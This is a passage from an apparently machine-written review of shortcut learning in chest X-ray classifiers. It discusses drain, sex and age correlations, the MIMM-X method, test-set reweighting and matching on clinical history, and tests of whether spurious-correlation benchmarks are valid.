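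Kina and Petersen's proposed correction keeps the network unchanged and adjusts its output separately for patients with and without drains, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. If 75% of training patients with drains had the disease and 25% of those without drains did, the correction would divide the odds by 3 for a patient with a drain and multiply them by 3 for a patient without one. A prediction of 60% for a patient with a drain would become 33%. After this step, the AUC was 0.73 on both aligned and conflicting images.

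The network had therefore still learned signs of the disease. Without a reference model trained at q = 0.5, we can't tell whether it learned them as well as it could have. In Gowda and colleagues' atelectasis experiment, a stronger correlation did reduce what the model learned about the disease itself.

Kina and Petersen trained a network to label the drains, then kept only the images for which it was most confident that a drain was present or absent. These drains may be easier for a network to detect than most. The test set also has only 100 images, about 25 for each combination of drain and diagnosis, so each AUC has a standard error of about 0.07. That error is small compared with a rise from 0.23 to 0.73, but too large for ranking methods with similar scores.

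*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) includes a reference model trained on balanced data. This model reached 56.0% accuracy in its worst group, while the same classifier reached 33.3% with standard training on data in which drains and pneumothorax were correlated. The correlation therefore lowered worst-group accuracy by about 23 percentage points. But a drain shortcut in the training data cannot explain the reference model's remaining 44% error in its worst group.

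#### Sex, age and other attributes

Jabbour and colleagues trained models on data with perfect correlations. In one training set, all the patients with the disease were of one sex and all those without it were of the other. The researchers tested the models on patients among whom sex and disease were unrelated.

| Training data | Label | AUC without the correlation | AUC with it |
|---|---|---|---|
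| Respiratory failure patients | Heart failure | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Pneumonia | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert | Pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Correlations with age, body mass index, race, marital status and insurance also lowered AUC. These correlations were perfect, so the scores reflect the worst case rather than performance at the correlation strengths found in ordinary data.

They also point out that resampling selects different patients for each strength of correlation, so other properties of the training set change too. To avoid this, they kept the same patients and blurred the images slightly, using one of two filters depending on the diagnosis. They made three versions, in which a network could tell the filters apart with AUCs of 0.98, 0.85 and 0.73. In all three versions, the filter predicted the diagnosis perfectly in training, but only the first two versions clearly lowered diagnostic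 accuracy. Availability therefore mattered here, as it did for the pictures of birds.

As a remedy, they trained the whole network to detect pneumonia, on data in which pneumonia was unrelated to the attribute, and then retrained only the last layer for heart failure. When heart failure was perfectly correlated with age in the heart failure data, this raised AUC from 0.66 to 0.84. The test set had only 111 patients, so the confidence intervals were wide (0.54–0.77 and 0.73–0.92).

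#### Several correlations at once

Fay used CheXpert to study pleural effusion with more than one shortcut. In one experiment, both sex and age had a correlation of q = 0.9 with the diagnosis. In another, only sex had this correlation, while age and accompanying diseases kept their natural frequencies. The new method, MIMM-X, divides a network's features into separate parts for the diagnosis and for each attribute, and penalises the network if the diagnosis part shares information with the others. The table shows accuracy.

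| Training | Same correlation | Reversed | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sex and age set to 0.9* | | | |
| Standard | 82.6% | 42.6% | 64.0% |
| Scarce groups resampled | 77.7% | 70.3% | 76.4% |
| MIMM-X | 86.3% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| *Only sex set to 0.9* | | | |
| Standard | 85.4% | 57.4% | 71.5% |
| Scarce groups resampled | 74.2% | 69.4% | 71.4% |
| MIMM-X | 81.7% | 70.2% | 72.9% |

MIMM-X did not fully meet Fay's own criterion for avoiding the shortcuts. Its accuracy on the reversed set was 15.9 points lower in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, compared with 7.4 and 4.8 for simple resampling. In the second experiment, the corrections mostly raised accuracy on conflicting images and lowered it on aligned ones. They did not make the model better overall, since all three methods had nearly the same accuracy on the balanced set.

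Fay left the natural correlations with age and accompanying disease uncontrolled to make the second experiment more realistic. The reversed set changes only the correlation with sex, so the experiment shows that MIMM-X can work when natural correlations are present, but not that it removes their influence.

### Matching patients on their risk before the X-ray

A drain or an ECG lead is only one sign of how ill a patient is. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2026), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, instead summarised a patient's history as the probability of each finding before the X-ray. They estimated this probability from the discharge summaries of earlier hospital stays, using only MIMIC-CXR patients who had been in hospital before. The summaries alone predicted pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.712 and pneumonia with an AUC of 0.592.

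They used a model with standard training and adjusted only the test set, in two ways, so that the patient's history no longer predicted the diagnosis.

In the first, they gave each image the weight P(y) / P(y | C), where C is the probability estimated from the notes. Puli and colleagues used the same weighting, with the image border in place of C. It gives more weight to surprising cases, such as a pneumothorax in a patient with a low C, to match a population where history and diagnosis are unrelated.

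In the second, they paired each image that showed the finding with one that didn't, choosing patients with nearly the same C. Because findings are rare, this kept nearly all the positive images and discarded most of the negative ones. The negative images that remained came mainly from patients whose history suggested disease.

AUC fell for all 13 findings after either weighting or matching. The drop was statistically significant for six findings after weighting and for all 13 after matching. From the original test set to the matched one, AUC fell from 0.879 to 0.722 for pneumothorax and from 0.92 to 0.85 for pleural effusion.

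The larger drops after matching are weak evidence of a shortcut. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that high-risk patients without the finding may be harder to diagnose because they often have other visible abnormalities. The weighted results are a better guide, since weighting keeps the original proportions of high-risk and low-risk patients. They suggest that signs of a patient's history improve the model's performance, but by less than the matched results imply.

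The matched test set is useful to a doctor who already suspects a pneumothorax, because its AUC of 0.722 is closer than 0.879 to what the model can contribute in that situation.

### When does a benchmark test what it claims to test?

A benchmark can show that models fail and still be a poor way to choose between corrections. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best of 22 methods on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, was the second worst on NICO++, another image collection. They propose three tests for a benchmark:

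1. Standard training fails on some group. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
2. Different methods receive different scores. They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. Similar benchmarks agree. Two benchmarks on which the shortcut causes a similar amount of difficulty should favour the same methods, and agreement should decline as that difficulty diverges.

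The third test needs a measure of difficulty, which Bell and colleagues call K. They train one model in the standard way and another with each image weighted by the inverse of its group's size, so that all groups count equally. K compares the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels in the worst group:

K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | standard model) ]

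For example, if the reweighted model assigns the correct label a probability of 40% for a typical image in that group and the standard model assigns it 10%, K per image is ln 4, or about 1.4. A K near 0 means discouraging the shortcut makes little difference.

Mutual information can't replace K because it depends only on how often each label occurs with each attribute, not on how easily a model can recognise either. Replacing the backgrounds in Waterbirds with noise would stop a model from using them, and putting the noise on the birds instead would make the model rely more on the background, but neither change would affect the mutual information between background and bird. When Bell and colleagues tried both, K fell in the first case and rose in the second. Likewise, in X-rays, the mutual information between hospital and label doesn't depend on how hard the finding is to see.

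K depends on how well the reweighted model works, which is a weakness. Bell and colleagues obtained almost the same values with a different correction method (correlation 0.97), but both methods need group labels and enough images in the smallest group.

#### What this implies for CXRMultisite

CheXpert did well on all three tests, with a K of 1.35, close to the 1.32 of Waterbirds. But the attributes were race and gender, the label was whether the image showed any finding, and all the images came from one hospital. The result therefore provides little evidence about hospital shortcuts. Bell and colleagues did not test CXRMultisite, the large Boston–Stanford dataset.

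CXRMultisite would easily pass the first test. A model trained the standard way labels every image healthy, so its accuracy has a standard deviation of at least 50 points across the groups, compared with 31.5 for CheXpert. But pneumonia is so rare that the model would fail this way even without a hospital shortcut.

The result of the second test is harder to predict. With hospital labels, the best method scored well above standard training in the worst group, but its score varied so much between runs that small differences between methods would mean little. A proper test would need more test images in the smallest group and scores for all methods over more runs.

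The third test would require measuring K and the agreement with other benchmarks. K would probably be high, but because pneumonia is rare rather than because of the hospital. Only about 0.2% of the Boston training images show pneumonia, so a standard model should give most Boston pneumonia patients a very low probability of the disease. If it gave them 0.2%, a reweighted model that had learned nothing and gave every image 50% would produce a K of about 5.5. Comparing the reweighted model with one that corrects only for the rarity of pneumonia would isolate the part of K that comes from the hospital. Measuring K on balanced-label versions at several values of q would be even better, because it would show whether K rises with the correlation, as it did for Waterbirds.

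### Do the designs favour the same methods?

Developers who use a controlled benchmark to choose a correction assume it will also work on natural artifacts. No study seems to rank the same methods on resampled hospitals, injected markers and natural artifacts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, finds that researchers rarely compare similar methods, partly because different groups use different terms for the same problem.

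The closest evidence comes from Jabbour and colleagues, who tested the same four training procedures on resampled attributes and on injected filters, using images from the same patients. Their two-stage procedure beat standard training on every attribute and filter. It was also the best of the four overall, except on the filter that was hardest to recognise, where another procedure scored 0.83 against its 0.82. These results are encouraging, but both designs were controlled, and all the corrective procedures relied on pretraining with other X-ray data.

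Bell and colleagues' results suggest that similar difficulty is not enough to choose a method. For each dataset, they selected the method that did best on the benchmark closest in difficulty (K). This helped on five of eight datasets, but not on CheXpert. The closest benchmark to CheXpert was Citybirds, a variant of Waterbirds, and the best method on Citybirds reached 73.95% worst-group accuracy on CheXpert, compared with 74.21% for the method with the best average over all valid benchmarks.

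A direct comparison would need images from two hospitals, with every drain labeled by radiologists. Researchers could use them to build three training sets of equal size, one with a hospital shortcut, one with a drain shortcut and one with an injected marker. Each shortcut would have the same odds ratio, and the other two features would be balanced. Researchers would then rank the same methods on each set and correlate the rankings. They would also need to repeat each ranking with new training runs and new test patients, because noise in each ranking limits how closely two rankings can agree.
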